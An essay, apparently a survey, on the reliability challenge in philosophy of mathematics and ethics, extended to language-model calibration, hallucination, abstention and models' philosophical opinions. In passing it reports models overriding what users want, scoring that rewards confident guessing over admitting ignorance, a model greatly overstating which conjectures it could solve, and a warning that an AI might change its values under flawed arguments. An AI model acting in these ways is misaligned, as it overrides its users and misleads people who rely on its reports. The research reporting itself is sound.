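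The explanation need not convince a sceptic. Biologists can explain how eyes and brains evolved to give people mostly accurate beliefs about nearby objects. They rely on their own eyes in this research, so the explanation is circular, but it still shows how vision could be reliable if the world is roughly as it looks. Platonists seem unable to offer even a circular explanation of this kind.

Gödel thought we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms force themselves on us as true. This might be a reason to believe the axioms, but Field already grants that people have reasons. Clarke-Doane argues in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* that philosophers have often confused justifying a set of beliefs with explaining why they are reliable. Even as a justification, the comparison with perception has a weakness. Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023) point out in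 *Intuition and Observation* that scientists agree on the observations their theories have to fit, but mathematicians don't agree on the intuitions axioms have to fit.

### Street's argument about values

Field's challenge doesn't depend on the strangeness of abstract objects. It arises wherever the truths are supposed to be independent of human minds, so it extends to morality. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives an evolutionary version. The target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or right whatever attitudes people have or would have on reflection. Applied to morality, the argument is:

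1. Natural selection strongly influenced people's moral judgments.
2. According to realists, some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
3. Either natural selection had some relation to those truths or it had none.
4. If it had none, most moral judgments are probably wrong, unless there was an enormous coincidence.
5. If it had some relation, realists must say that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
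6. That is a poor scientific explanation, because a simpler and clearer one is available.
7. So realists must accept either that most moral judgments are probably wrong or a poor scientific explanation.

The evidence for the first premise is that people in very different cultures value their own survival, put their children before strangers and feel that they should return favours. Chimpanzees also tend to help those who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks selection acted directly on basic tendencies like these, and only indirectly on considered judgments, which culture and reflection also shape. But with different tendencies, people would have made different judgments. Male lions often kill cubs that are not theirs, and the mothers soon mate with those males. If humans had evolved like lions, they would presumably have had different views about infanticide. Street admits that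 the biology is speculative and that the argument depends on it.

To illustrate the fourth premise, Street imagines setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck. Realists can reply that people can use reasoning to correct their moral judgments. Street answers that we can assess a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, so if selection distorted all of them, reflection will only make the distorted judgments more consistent.

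The simpler explanation in the sixth premise is that moral judgments got our ancestors to behave in useful ways. The judgment that one should return favours links a situation to a response, much as a reflex makes a hand pull back from a hot surface. This judgment would have been just as useful if there were no moral truths. Street concludes that we should give up realism and accept that moral truths depend on our attitudes.

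Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering what follows if a claim such as "pleasure is usually good" is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, selection led people roughly the right way by making them value pleasure. If it is false, people are badly mistaken, and realists can accept that. Skarsaune argues that in either case Street has given realists nothing new to worry about.

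But creatures with quite different values could say the same. Street also imagines people who evolved like social insects and cared about their own survival only as far as it served the community. They could assume that the community's welfare is what matters and conclude that selection had led them to the right values. The biological explanation of vision is more informative because it could have shown that our eyes are unreliable. Scientists relied on their own eyes to study vision, and they still discovered blind spots and optical illusions.

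### Comparing morality with mathematics

Clarke-Doane (2020), in *Morality and Mathematics*, disputes the common view that Street's argument about morality is more convincing than Field's about mathematics. He argues that mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or empirically justified than moral ones, and that their origins are no more reassuring. Mathematicians do prove theorems, but only from axioms. On his view, anyone who rejects moral realism because of doubts about how people could know moral facts should reject mathematical realism too.

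The claim about origins is surprising, because evolution seems to favour true arithmetic. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that people who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would not have survived, because 2 + 3 = 5. For example, if someone sees two lions enter a cave, then three more, and thinks the cave is empty after four come out, they are in serious danger.

But the danger comes from lions, not numbers. If there are exactly two lions, exactly three others and no more, then there are five. We can state this without referring to numbers, by saying that there is a lion, and another lion, and so on. It is a truth of logic, and it would hold even if numbers did not exist. In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane attributes the apparent advantage of mathematics partly to a confusion between arithmetical truths and logical truths of this kind. *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* describes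 a resulting argument against platonism that parallels Street's, in which the arithmetical beliefs that were useful to have are the ones that correspond to the logical truths.

The parallel is incomplete, however, because a person whose sums were wrong would soon make wrong predictions about lions, while no similar observation would expose a false moral principle. This check on sums supports using arithmetic to count things, but it doesn't explain how anyone could know about numbers that exist independently of the things we count.

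### If the truth had been different

Field often objects that mathematicians would have had the same beliefs even if the mathematical facts had been different. Philosophers call a belief *sensitive* when the person would not have held it if it had been false. Your belief that it is raining is sensitive if, on a dry day, you would have looked out of the window and seen no rain.

This test is hard to apply to 2 + 2 = 4, which could not have been false. On the standard account, every "if" sentence that starts from an impossible supposition is true, so every belief in a necessary truth counts as sensitive. The philosopher David Lewis accepted something similar, writing that if a belief is a necessary truth, there is no possibility of being wrong, however the belief arose. But then someone who correctly guesses a digit of pi by rolling a die also has a sensitive belief.

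Perhaps we can reason about some impossible suppositions after all. Field points out that we know what would follow if the axiom of choice were false: for instance, there would be two infinite sets neither of which was at least as large as the other. Mathematicians would presumably have accepted the axiom anyway, since sets have no effect on them, so their belief in it fails the test. The belief that it is wrong to kill one's own children also fails, because natural selection would have favoured that belief even if it were right to kill them. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 may pass. Field mentions the argument that if the mathematical facts were different, the same laws of physics would have different observable consequences, which people might have noticed.

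But on this reading, the test also counts against everyday beliefs. Some philosophers think that when atoms are arranged in the shape of a car, there are only the atoms and no car. Clarke-Doane observes that if they were right, everything would look the same and we would still believe in cars. Few people see this as a reason to doubt that cars exist.

### If the belief could easily have been different

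A belief is *safe* if the person could not easily have had a false belief about the same matter using the same method. A belief about the weather can be unsafe because the weather could easily have changed without the person noticing, or because the person could easily have misjudged the weather as it was. A necessary truth could not have been otherwise, so a true belief in one is unsafe only if the belief could easily have been different. In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* (2022), Clarke-Doane argues that the reliability challenge arises to the extent that our beliefs could easily have been different.

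The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 passes easily if it is true, because it is hard to see how people who count pebbles could have settled on another answer.

The axiom of choice is less secure. Levy traces belief in it to the same picture of infinitely many independent choices that makes the idea of an arbitrary set seem clear. Levy accepts this picture with some doubts and understands why others are more cautious. Mathematicians who had grown up with the rival axiom of determinacy might have preferred it. A platonist could reply that the axiom of choice fits best with the rest of mathematics, so any careful community would eventually have adopted it. Clarke-Doane sketches a general argument of this kind. If evolution made people's most basic mathematical beliefs inevitable, and sound methods lead from those beliefs to the standard theories, then belief in the theories is safe too. The argument doesn't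 extend to the continuum hypothesis, because neither the hypothesis nor its negation seems to belong to the best overall system.

The belief that it is wrong to kill one's own children may be very safe. If selection made it nearly inevitable, people could not easily have believed anything else. Clarke-Doane notes the irony that an evolutionary argument against a belief can be a sign that the belief is safe. Whether people could *easily* have evolved like Street's lions, and so held other views, depends on how far back we imagine history changing, and there is no agreed measure of this. Belief in average utilitarianism is less safe on almost any measure, since philosophers with the same training disagree about it.

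### The stuck machine

According to Clarke-Doane's proposed principle of Modal Security, information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind, without showing that they are false, only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. If that is right, and if our basic moral and mathematical beliefs were inevitable, neither Field nor Street has given us such a reason. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020), in *Modal Security*, note that the philosopher John Pollock's well-known definition of undermining evidence may imply the principle.

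In one of Clarke-Doane's test cases, a machine labels sentences "valid" if they are true by logic alone and "invalid" otherwise. People have confirmed all its labels except the last five, which are all "valid". We then learn that the machine was stuck when it produced those five. A valid sentence could not have been invalid, and a stuck machine could not easily have given a different label. Yet we should clearly stop relying on the last five labels. It would be spurious generalization to keep relying on them because the earlier ones were right.

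Clarke-Doane replies that the machine could easily have received an invalid sentence, which it would also have labelled "valid", so its labels are not safe as a group. This reply works if we judge the machine by all the sentences it might have received, but not if we consider only the five it did receive. Clarke-Doane admits that the principle may not be applicable without a good reason for grouping beliefs one way rather than another.

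Schwarz, in *Access, safety, and sensitivity*, thinks that neither test addresses the real problem. Suppose that whenever people think about a moral question, the moral facts directly cause them to believe the right answer, but nobody knows this. Their beliefs would be safe and sensitive, but they would have no reason to trust them. For Schwarz, what matters is whether an intuition is evidence. Let P be the axiom of choice and E the fact that it seems true to you. Then E supports P only if your credences beforehand, assuming they were reasonable, satisfied

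Pr(E | P) > Pr(E | not P).

Suppose your initial credence in the axiom is 50%, and you think there is a 90% chance it would seem true to you if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. When it does seem true, your credence should rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. But if you think the chance is 90% either way, because almost anyone with your education would find the axiom plausible, your credence should stay at 50%.

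This condition makes sense for necessary truths, because we can be uncertain about them, as we are about uncalculated digits of pi. It also gives the right result for the stuck machine, which would have output "valid" whether or not the sentence was valid. And it explains why the inevitability of a moral belief isn't very reassuring. If selection would have produced the belief whatever the moral facts were, our holding it is no evidence that it is true.

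The condition does not settle which prior credences are reasonable. Someone who starts by assuming that moral intuitions tend to be right will become confident of many moral claims. Someone who assumes that these intuitions are unrelated to the truth will not, and no observation will show which of the two people is right.

### Making every consistent theory true

Mark Balaguer's answer to Field is "full-blooded platonism", the view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. On this view, any consistent theory correctly describes some of these objects. Mathematicians who accept the axiom of choice and those who accept determinacy instead are both right, but about different kinds of sets. Whatever they had believed would have been true, as long as it was consistent. Field agrees that this would make mathematical knowledge intelligible.

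But Balaguer's view makes beliefs reliable by removing what the dispute was about. Someone sure of the continuum hypothesis wanted to be right where others were wrong, but on this view someone equally sure of its negation is just as right. The view also helps only with safety. Balaguer concedes that the physical world would be exactly the same without mathematical objects, so people would believe in them even if they did not exist.

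Mathematicians would still need to know which theories are consistent, and that is a question about arithmetic. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) recommends that realists be pluralists about all of mathematics except arithmetic. This leaves unexplained how people could be reliable about arithmetic.

The drawback is even more serious for morality. If every consistent moral code correctly describes its own kind of rightness, someone who knew all the moral facts would still have to decide which code to follow. Clarke-Doane accepts that knowing the moral facts doesn't settle what to do.

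### Relying on science

Another reply is that we should believe in mathematics because science cannot do without it. On this view, the evidence for a physical theory also supports the mathematics in it. Mark Steiner added that any scientific explanation of why people believe the axioms of arithmetic would include those axioms, so the truth of arithmetic helps explain the belief. Gilbert Harman contrasted mathematics with morality, because scientists never seem to need moral principles to explain what they observe.

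Field objects that science uses only a fairly small part of mathematics. The support that part gets from science may extend to other axioms that fit well with it, but is unlikely to reach the continuum hypothesis. Paul Horwich, replying to Clarke-Doane, thinks that science still gives mathematics a clear advantage over morality, at least where the mathematics describes physical things such as the geometry of spacetime. Clarke-Doane answers that modern particle physics leaves no useful distinction between mathematical and physical things. Even if Horwich is right, having good reason to accept some mathematics doesn't explain how our beliefs came to match independent mathematical objects.

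### Does the challenge undermine too much?

Levy points out that nobody can survey all the numbers below 10 to the power of a googol, just as nobody can survey all the infinitely many whole numbers. Anyone who rejects infinite sets because human minds have no access to them should therefore also doubt that every question about these finite numbers has an answer, which few are willing to do. Street faces a similar objection, which the Harvard seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes as common. Evolution also shaped our judgments about what counts as a good reason to believe something, so if Street's argument defeats realism about morality, it should defeat realism about evidence too, which many people find absurd.

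Such objections are a good reason to think something in the argument is wrong, but they don't identify the mistake or explain why our beliefs match the facts. Some of the unwelcome consequences are also less alarming than they seem. Looking at a car park gives us no evidence about whether atoms make up cars or are merely arranged in the shape of cars, but nearly everything we need to know about cars is the same either way.

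### Reasoners whose training we can repeat

Developers can test how easily an AI model's beliefs could have been different by retraining it with a different teacher, a different collection of texts or the same texts in another order. If its belief about the axiom of choice changes while the fact stays the same, the belief is not safe. We can't test human moral beliefs this way because nobody can rerun human evolution.

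Suppose developers train 100 models in such ways, and 70 accept the axiom while 30 reject it. If there is a fact about whether the axiom is true, this way of training produces the right answer either 70% or 30% of the time. A model that is 99% confident is therefore overconfident, unless there is reason to think its training was better than the others'. If all 100 models accept the axiom and it is true, the belief passes the test. But if the models learned from much the same human writing, they would probably have agreed even if the axiom were false, so their agreement is weak evidence by Schwarz's standard.

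In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), the philosophers Dale and Saad apply arguments like Street's to AI, mainly to the human values that developers might give it. They start with an example based on one of Richard Joyce's. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. If evolution shaped our values as the pill shaped that belief, an AI that faithfully adopted human values would adopt their mistakes too. Telling the AI to follow whichever moral theory is true doesn't avoid the problem, because the decision to do that also rests on a value judgment.

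Dale and Saad do not assume that such arguments succeed. Some of the arguments target only particular values, such as egoism or the desire for retribution, and leave other values that people could use to correct the mistakes. Dale and Saad also warn that even an unsound argument of this kind might lead an AI to change its values.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?* Evolution did not select people for knowing philosophical truths, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks people know many of them, including that average utilitarianism is false. Whatever made this possible could plausibly work for AI too, and AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions anyway. But the premise that people have this knowledge assumes the reliability that Street and Field want explained. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that if a reasoner's starting points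 are wrong, careful reasoning may only make the reasoner more consistent.

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai asks why people are better at philosophy than we would expect evolution to make them. Perhaps almost any intelligent mind would have this ability, or it is a side effect of selection for something else, or it is luck. We can expect AIs to have it too if the first explanation is right, but they might lack it under the other two. An AI that learned philosophy from human writing would probably agree with us in all three cases, though, so we can't learn from its agreement which explanation is right.

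## Why a language model is confident, with and without known answers

A language model tends to agree with human writers about philosophy because the first stage of its training rewards it for predicting what they write. Later training makes the model more useful and changes how confident it sounds. A model will readily give an answer about the continuum hypothesis, even though no one can check that answer at either stage.

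### What predicting text rewards

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, it does this across an enormous collection of writing. If it assigns probability q to the token that actually comes next, its loss is −ln q. This "log loss" is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

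Suppose many passages take a position on some claim. Of these, 70% assert it and 30% deny it, and nothing earlier in a passage gives away which it will do. If the model predicts an assertion with probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This comes to 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.61 for 70%, 0.76 for 90% and 1.39 for 99%. The best prediction is exactly 70%, where the slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so even if it is, a model that gives it 99% does much worse than one that gives it 70%.

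Log loss is a sound way to score probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the real one. The paper compares models' predictions with the known probabilities in invented cases, such as a paper under peer review that has an 86% chance of acceptance. In pretraining, however, the model predicts whether a passage will assert the claim, and the real probability of that is 70%.

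On most settled matters, what people write closely follows the truth. People write that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and readers correct anyone who names another city. A model that predicts such text well gives high probabilities to true statements, which looks like knowledge and is just as useful. Nobody knows of such a link between writing and truth for the continuum hypothesis. If 70% of the passages that take a side reject the hypothesis, a good model gives rejection a probability of 70%, so its confidence is calibrated to opinion.

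It may not even match the opinions of experts, since people with strong views tend to write more. Many passages about the continuum hypothesis also take no side and only mention that it is independent of ZFC. A model that repeats this proven result is correct, but its answer doesn't show what credence, if any, it gives the hypothesis itself.

The 70% is also an average over different kinds of text. Suppose half of the passages come from textbooks and half from web forums. The claim is asserted in 95% of the textbook passages and 45% of the forum passages. A good model will give 95% after an opening that reads like a textbook and 45% after one that reads like a forum post. Log loss gives no reason to call either figure the model's real credence.

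A language model can learn popular misconceptions from the text it is trained on. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose wrong options repeat common errors. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven small open models on it. The smallest got 22.4% right, slightly less than the roughly 26% expected from random guessing. The largest got 78.5%, so a better model can often avoid popular errors. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model, still made fluent, confident and systematically wrong claims on these questions. Careful writers can at least outnumber or correct those who repeat a misconception, but they disagree with each other about the continuum hypothesis.

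### Calibrated to the training text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple argument that pretraining should produce calibrated models. Suppose all the outputs above some probability threshold have 60% of a model's total probability but make up only 50% of the training text. Lowering their probabilities slightly, and raising the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. So no such gap can remain if training has minimized the loss.

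This argument compares the model with its training text. Kalai and colleagues assume that the text contains no errors, to show that models would make mistakes even then. Under this assumption, a model that agrees with the text is also correct. The assumption fails when passages contradict each other on a question that has a true answer, because at least one of them must be wrong.

A calibrated model can still output falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, its best prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365, and any date it outputs will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

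Each of those replies read as a plain statement of fact, and only repeating the question revealed the uncertainty. Similarly, a model that assigns 70% probability to rejecting the continuum hypothesis may flatly reject it in seven conversations out of ten and accept it just as flatly in the other three. Someone who sees only one conversation can't tell that the model could have given the opposite answer.

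### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train a model further on conversations and tasks. They often use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high scores more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring methods encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday therefore raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

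They propose to announce a confidence threshold t with each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it is better to admit ignorance. An answer that is 95% likely to be right is worth 0.5 on average.

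Nobody can penalize a wrong answer about the continuum hypothesis, because nobody knows which answer is wrong. A model therefore learns when to answer only from questions with answer keys. If the scoring rewarded guesses on those questions, the model may also guess on questions where guessing was never rewarded, which would be spurious generalization. Better scoring would probably reduce this habit, but a model could still misjudge its chance of being right on a question unlike any that was scored.

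Developers can also train a model on people's ratings of its answers, even without an answer key. On a disputed question, a rating can reflect only which answer the rater prefers. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) suggests that such training may give models strong preferences in moral cases where common sense has no obvious answer.

### Probabilities in the output and confidence in words

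One common way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, for example to the letters A, B, C and D. Another is to ask the model for a figure such as "80% sure", which it generates like any other text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by the other.

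Reinforcement learning can make both a model's output probabilities and its stated confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for the four letters matched how often each was right, but afterwards they matched less well. According to *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), earlier research found that when models trained with reinforcement learning state their confidence in words, it is unreliable, usually more so than their output probabilities.

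*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an influential early study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, was more encouraging. It found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and measured the probability the models assigned to "True". They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

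Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared such self-checks with ordinary output probabilities in several small models. The percentages here show how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% being chance. On school science questions, the self-check raised this figure from 56% to 89% for one model with seven billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the self-check raised that model's figure only from 59% to 67%, and lowered a smaller model's from 56% to 36%. For another small model, rewording the self-check changed the result from 55% to 62%. A self-check seems to be least useful where the model has learned a popular error, perhaps because the same error affects both the answer and the check.

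Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, object that a model trained on human writing learns how confident people sound, but not how reliable they are when they sound that way. They work for a company that promotes a different kind of model, and their objection is weaker for models trained to state accurate probabilities. But Shen's results fit it well. Each of the eleven small models had a median stated confidence between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions, regardless of its size. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to their similarly high confidence. If a model that gets 34% of the science questions right is about as confident as one that gets 92% right, we can learn almost nothing from the confidence such models state on a question without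 a known answer.

### Calibration results from 2026

Larger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always guessing among four options and stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

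Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, and five models scored worse than 0.1875. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so these figures don't show that the best models were perfectly calibrated.

A quarter of the questions were about facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25%, although they guessed right more often than that. This is sensible, if slightly too cautious, and shows that a model can learn to express ignorance.

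But the 25% comes from the number of options. If we asked a model with this habit whether the continuum hypothesis is true or false, it would give each answer 50%. If we instead offered it four sizes for the continuum (ℵ<sub>1</sub>, ℵ<sub>2</sub>, ℵ<sub>3</sub> or something larger), it would give each 25%, although the first option is the continuum hypothesis. Somebody wrote the four options for the kiosk knowing that one was right and the others were plausible, but nobody has chosen the options for the continuum that way.

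Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis would hold up in a direct test. Half of the hypotheses did, so answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not do significantly better than this. They ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times out of four, but their probabilities were generally too low.

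Training helped a great deal. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model to minimise its error on hypotheses with known results, and its best version scored 0.177. A version trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third remained fairly well calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones.

This result supports only a limited conclusion, because half of the hypotheses in each of the three areas were true by design. A model that moves towards 50% whenever it has little evidence will look calibrated in any area built this way. If only 5% of the hypotheses in a new area were true, doing the same would make it badly overconfident. Nobody knows what percentage of philosophical theories or new axioms of set theory are true, or which claims to count when calculating it.

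### Forecasts about open conjectures

In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, then had it attempt all of them. They excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine.

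The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the list was made. If a model overestimates its chances on some problems and underestimates them on others, a list of the problems with the highest estimates will contain mostly overestimates. Even so, a shortfall of 45 solutions is very large. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof.

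These forecasts were about whether the model would find a proof or a counterexample, not whether the conjectures were true. Someone can be 99% sure of Goldbach's conjecture and give themselves almost no chance of proving it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of models' credences in the truth of open conjectures.

Such a study has become practical. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that models with a few simple tools settled 147 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, with computer-checked proofs, for at most $50 per attempt. Researchers could first record models' credences in all 492, then score them on the conjectures that are later settled. This would be much better than relying on the record of famous conjectures, because nobody would be choosing the cases with hindsight. But the 345 unsettled conjectures would remain unscored, and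 those are more like the questions that will never have an answer.

### Recognising a question without an answer

Several benchmarks test whether models decline to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Training models to reason at length before answering made them 24% worse at declining, on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped, but did not solve the problem.

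We would expect this if most of that training used problems that have answers. A model that has worked through thousands of solvable problems has rarely been rewarded for giving up. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem can't be solved, but still fail to decline it. If so, part of the difficulty is getting the models to use information they already have.

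Researchers have begun to train models for this directly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the prompt indicates the reward for "I don't know", which is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds that reward. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish questions that have no answer from questions they aren't good enough to answer.

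The designers of these tests know which questions are unanswerable. For example, they can check whether a problem omits a necessary measurement, and a model can learn to recognise such omissions from labelled examples. So a model can reliably identify questions that nobody can answer without having reliable beliefs about their answers.

A model can sometimes do better than decline to answer an unverifiable question. A credence of 10% that a remote digit of pi is a 7 is well supported, and so is very high confidence in Dyson's conjecture about reversed powers of two. A model that had learned to be cautious and answered "I don't know" to both would hide a large difference in the evidence.

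The 2025 UQ benchmark collects 500 Stack Exchange questions that are merely unsolved. Since there is no answer key, other models screen the proposed answers before people check them. This can measure progress on questions whose answers somebody will eventually be able to check. If no person can judge an answer, the screening only shows whether other models, which may have learned from much the same text, rate it as correct.

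### Models' philosophical opinions

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, professional philosophers gave their views on the main disputes in their field. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave the same survey to a range of AI models. The models' answers often agreed on questions that divide philosophers.

Predicting text alone would not make models unanimous. If 60% of relevant passages support a view, a model that reproduces the frequencies will support it about 60% of the time. But if later training teaches models to give the most likely answer, they will all support that view every time, even though people are split 60–40. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also favoured some positions more than the philosophers did, such as vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Freeborn suggests training data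 and developers' standing instructions as possible causes.

He is cautious about calling these answers beliefs. Models often play a role that the prompt suggests, and may change their answers under pressure from the user. Textbooks and forums call for different predictions, so a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and can give a utilitarian's answer in one conversation and a Kantian's in the next.

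Leading models also respond differently to the same ethical dilemmas, according to The Decoder, which reports that Claude is more willing than Grok to override what a user wants and that priming a model can change its choices. Models that agree on a survey may therefore still act differently.

The 2024 study of moral scenarios tested how stable a model's moral answers are by asking each question many times and in different wordings, and recording how often the model chose each option. This distinguishes a model that nearly always picks the same option from one that only sounds sure. But a model can pick the same option every time because its training gave it that preference, whatever the moral facts are. If changing the wording, role or developer changes the answer, the answer is not safe in the sense discussed in the last section.

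### Testing credences against each other

We can find some mistakes in a model's credences without knowing any answers. Suppose a model gives 70% to the continuum hypothesis and, in a separate conversation, 40% to the claim that the continuum has size ℵ<sub>2</sub>. The two claims can't both be true, so the credences should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 110%.

We can run similar checks wherever one claim implies another. The existence of an inaccessible cardinal implies that ZFC is consistent, so a model should not be more confident that such a cardinal exists than that ZFC is consistent. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether such checks could measure philosophical ability, gives an example from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars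 in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the second box behind. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, so a model should be at least as confident that this choice is right as that the theory is correct.

These checks are appealing because people who disagree about the answers can agree about how the answers should be related. They are also easy to run, because a model can generate many rewordings of a question and a program can compare the resulting probabilities. Models often fail these checks. A colleague who reposted Oesterheld's experiment reports surprisingly low consistency between answers to "which of these is more so?" and "which of these is less so?"

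Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. There are many ways to repair the credences of 70% and 40%. A model could give 80% to the continuum hypothesis, 15% to ℵ<sub>2</sub> and 5% to every other size together, or it could swap the first two figures. Both sets add up to 100%, and the check favours neither. A logical inductor's credences eventually pass every check of this kind, but two logical inductors can still disagree forever about an independent sentence.

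Consistency seems to be only a weak sign of good judgment. Oesterheld had models rate a set of critiques and 398 rewordings of them. Across 32 models, those whose ratings changed more under rewording also tended to rank the critiques less well, with a correlation of 0.38. Including one extremely inconsistent model that Oesterheld had left out as an outlier lowered the correlation to 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

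In practice, it matters more whether making a model more consistent also makes it better. Oesterheld tried 116 combinations of prompts and settings on GPT-5 Nano and found a clear but weak correlation of 0.24 between inconsistency and poor ranking. For the older Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was only 0.03. Oesterheld regards all of this as preliminary. The comparison also has to use critiques for which there is some standard of good ranking, so it can't show that consistency goes with accuracy where no such standard exists.

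A model can be consistent for bad reasons. A judge that gives everything the same rating never changes it when the wording changes, so Oesterheld adjusts the consistency measure for how much a model's ratings vary overall. A model that has thoroughly absorbed a popular misconception will also repeat it however the question is worded. Some developers use consistency to train models without labelled answers, but a reward for consistency alone can't distinguish true answers from equally consistent false ones.

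### Are contested moral questions undecidable?

Even a formally undecidable question could have a true answer. This counts against the more sweeping suggestion that contested moral questions are formally undecidable, so any answer a model gives to them is a hallucination. Undecidability would explain why people never agree on these questions, but the suggestion rests on confusing it with unverifiability.

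A sentence is undecidable only relative to a formal system. We could build one for average utilitarianism by taking the theory as an axiom and adding numbers for how well off people are in each outcome. Many moral questions would then be decidable, since we could compare two outcomes by calculating their averages. Critics of average utilitarianism would not be persuaded, because they reject the axiom. They disagree with the theory's supporters about which axioms to accept, not about a sentence that their shared axioms leave undecided.

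Computer scientists also call a problem undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly, as with the halting problem. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply this idea to AI systems that may answer "don't know". They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. Suppose an accurate system always responds, and consider a program that asks the system whether the program itself always halts. The program runs forever if the system answers yes, and otherwise stops at once.

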